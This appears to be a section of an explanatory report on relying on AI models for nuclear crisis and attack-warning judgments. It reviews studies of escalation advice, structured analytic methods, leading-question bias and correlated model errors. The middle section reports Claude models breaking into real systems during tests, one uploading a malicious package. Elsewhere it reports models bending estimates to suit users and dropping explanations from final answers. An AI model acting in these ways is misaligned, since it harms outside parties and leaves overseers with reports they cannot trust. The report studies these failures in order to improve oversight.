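An overseer would normally want the same evidence to produce the same answer. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. They wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis. They then varied which country had to decide and, in some versions, added sentences that increased the pressure on it. Eight leading models from American and Chinese developers answered every version five times, giving about 380,000 responses.

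In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. A model would show roughly that much agreement if it gave its usual answer 85% of the time and one alternative otherwise. Two overseers who each asked such a model once would get different answers about a quarter of the time.

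This variation does not measure how unpredictable the opponent is. The researchers used a setting that makes a model choose its words partly at random, so a model could give five different answers about a government whose decision was already certain. Asking repeatedly reveals the model's uncertainty, but averaging the answers will not correct a mistaken assumption that affects all of them.

Seven of the eight models recommended nuclear options most often when the country deciding was North Korea. That could reflect a sensible view of North Korea's position or a stereotype. The benchmark has no correct answers, so its results cannot show which. Its questions were also about what a country *should* do. A model might advise a government to show restraint while expecting it to attack, so an overseer who wants a prediction has to ask what the government will do.

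Other features that should be irrelevant can affect a model's recommendations. Jensen and colleagues cite an experiment in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

### Comparisons with people and governments

In 2024 Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices changed with the scenario. Payne adds that the models could not represent meaningful differences between opponents. This is a serious weakness because an adversary model has to distinguish a cautious leader from a reckless one.

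Matching the experts would not prove that a model was accurate, though, since the experts in Green's experiments did little better than guessing.

A comparison with what governments actually did would be better, but none of these studies includes one. Balakrishnan and colleagues reported in April 2025 that AI could not reliably predict invasions. Models have improved so much since then that someone should repeat the assessment.

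Past crises are a poor test of a model's predictions unless researchers take precautions. If a model is asked in 2026 whether Khrushchev would send missiles to Cuba, its training data almost certainly included the fact that he did. Researchers could disguise the countries, although a model might still identify the crisis. A safer test would use events that happen after the model's training ends, with its predictions recorded in advance. The test should include many crises that did not escalate, and should compare the model's predictions with those of someone who uses only the base rate.

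### Do analysts' methods help an AI model?

Developers can tell a model to follow the structured techniques that intelligence services teach, such as ACH, which did not make analysts more accurate in trials. *Before the Action* (Zhong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on HypoArena, a set of 988 cases in which a model has to propose explanations for incomplete evidence. The researchers built the cases from expert documents in six fields, including accident investigation, finance and biomedical science. They removed the conclusions and left the facts an investigator might have started with.

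Fifteen models worked through the cases twice, answering directly the first time. The second time, they could choose from twelve structured methods, including ACH and brainstorming, and build on the intermediate results. Another language model then compared the answers in pairs, and the researchers converted its verdicts into ratings.

The methods raised some models' ratings and lowered others'. Kimi K2.5 gained 88 points, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost nearly 60. The best and worst models were more than 360 points apart. The methods did not mainly help weaker models, since the correlation between a model's original rating and its gain was −0.10.

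One cause of the losses was *candidate compression*, the researchers' term for what happened when some models generated several plausible explanations in their intermediate work but left most of them out of the final answer. In a plausibility check, a model might generate a bluff, an exercise and an invasion as explanations but report only the invasion to the overseer. The overseer can guard against this by asking for every explanation the model generated, with a reason for each one it dropped.

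HypoArena measures how good the explanations look, not whether they are true. The AI judge's overall ranking closely matched that of human experts, but the experts were also judging only quality. None of the cases involved an opponent trying to deceive the investigator. The results are a reason to test a method with the model that will use it, but they do not show that any method makes a model better or worse at understanding a hostile government.

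### Leading questions

Moscow told its stations to find preparations for an attack, and they reported some. An overseer could make the same mistake with an AI model by asking it to "show that the neighbour is about to invade" instead of asking whether it is.

Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, measured the effect of such wording. They created artificial data on hospital prices before and after a merger, so they knew that the merger had raised average prices by 4.17% by the end of the period. They gave the data to 14 models with three different prompts. One asked the model to determine whether prices rose, another said the user wanted to show that they did, and the third said the user wanted to show that they did not. Including a second version of the data, about shops, the experiment produced 2,160 responses.

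The models that were most accurate with the neutral prompt often changed their conclusions most under pressure. With the same data and underlying question, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 all reported a much smaller price rise when the user wanted to show that there was none.

Allen and Peterson argue that a model asked to show something can present its findings sympathetically without changing its estimates, so the request need not turn it into an advocate. This is the right standard for a warning system, because an overseer needs to know what the evidence supports.

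The link between accuracy and instability may come partly from the measure of stability, which was the share of a model's original estimate that disappeared under pressure to find no effect. A poor model that originally found no price rise had no estimate to shrink, so it would look perfectly stable. But this does not explain the large shifts in the best models.

Allen and Peterson tested data analysis. Judgments about an enemy rest on vaguer evidence, and the pressure may be greater. An overseer can run a simple version of their test by giving the model the same evidence with a neutral question and with questions that lean each way. If the estimated chance of invasion is 60% when the user seems to expect one and 15% when the user doesn't, the estimate depends heavily on the user's apparent expectations and is a poor guide to what the neighbour will do.

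### When a model trusts the wrong premise

A false statement about the situation can mislead a model as much as a hint about the desired answer can. Between July and September 2026, the AI developer Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

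In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

The models were judging what was plausible in their own situation. A simulated test should not have included a real company's server, so signs of one were easy to discount. Israeli analysts made the same kind of error about Egypt's preparations for war in 1973. The NORAD alarm of November 1979 was the reverse case, in which a simulation looked real.

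The models reasonably gave the testers' statement a lot of weight at first. Suppose a model starts with odds of 99 to 1 that it is in a simulation, then finds evidence that is 50 times as likely on a real system as in a simulation. The probability that the system is real rises from 1% to about 34%. A simulation is still more likely, but a one-in-three chance of breaking into a real company is a good reason to stop and ask.

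An AI system judging a military warning could make this mistake if its instructions said that the neighbour was only holding an exercise. The overseer should therefore ask the system which statements it has accepted without checking and what evidence would contradict them. Developers could test this by giving a system a false premise along with clear evidence against it, and checking whether it points out the contradiction.

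### Would a second model help?

An overseer might ask a second AI model to check the first. As with two adversary models, if each is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong in only 1% of cases. If they always fail on the same cases, that rises to 10%, and the second model adds nothing. In between, when both have the same error rate *p* and the correlation between their errors is *r*, the chance that both are wrong is:

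*p*² + *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

Now suppose that each model calls 10% of true reports of an attack implausible, and 90% of false ones. When both call a report implausible, the strength of the evidence against it depends on the correlation:

| Correlation between errors | True reports that both models call implausible | Likelihood ratio in favour of a false report |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 81 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | about 16 |
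| 1 | 10% | 9 |

Even a moderate correlation removes most of the benefit. An overseer who assumed independence when the correlation was 0.5 would overstate the evidence fivefold.

Errors do overlap in practice. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On questions with four options, random errors would match only a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. The 60% figure cannot be used directly in the formula, because it measures how often wrong answers match rather than how often both models are wrong.

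The hospital experiment suggests that a leading prompt can also cause models to share an error. The same prompt sharply lowered the estimates of the four models, although they came from four different developers. Buying a second model from another company would therefore not have exposed the problem the way asking a neutral question would have.

An overseer can make two models less likely to share the same errors by giving them different evidence and hiding each one's answer from the other. For example, one might write an adversary model from the neighbour's past conduct, without knowing what the warning system has reported, while the other examines the satellite images.

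Researchers can also measure the overlap. If both models judged 100 reports with known answers and each got about ten wrong, independent errors would produce about one shared mistake, and complete overlap would produce about ten. But the overlap on false reports may differ from the overlap on true ones, and there are few real surprise attacks, so researchers would have to invent most of the true reports. The models might be more likely to accept a report of an invented attack than one of a real attack they can't explain.
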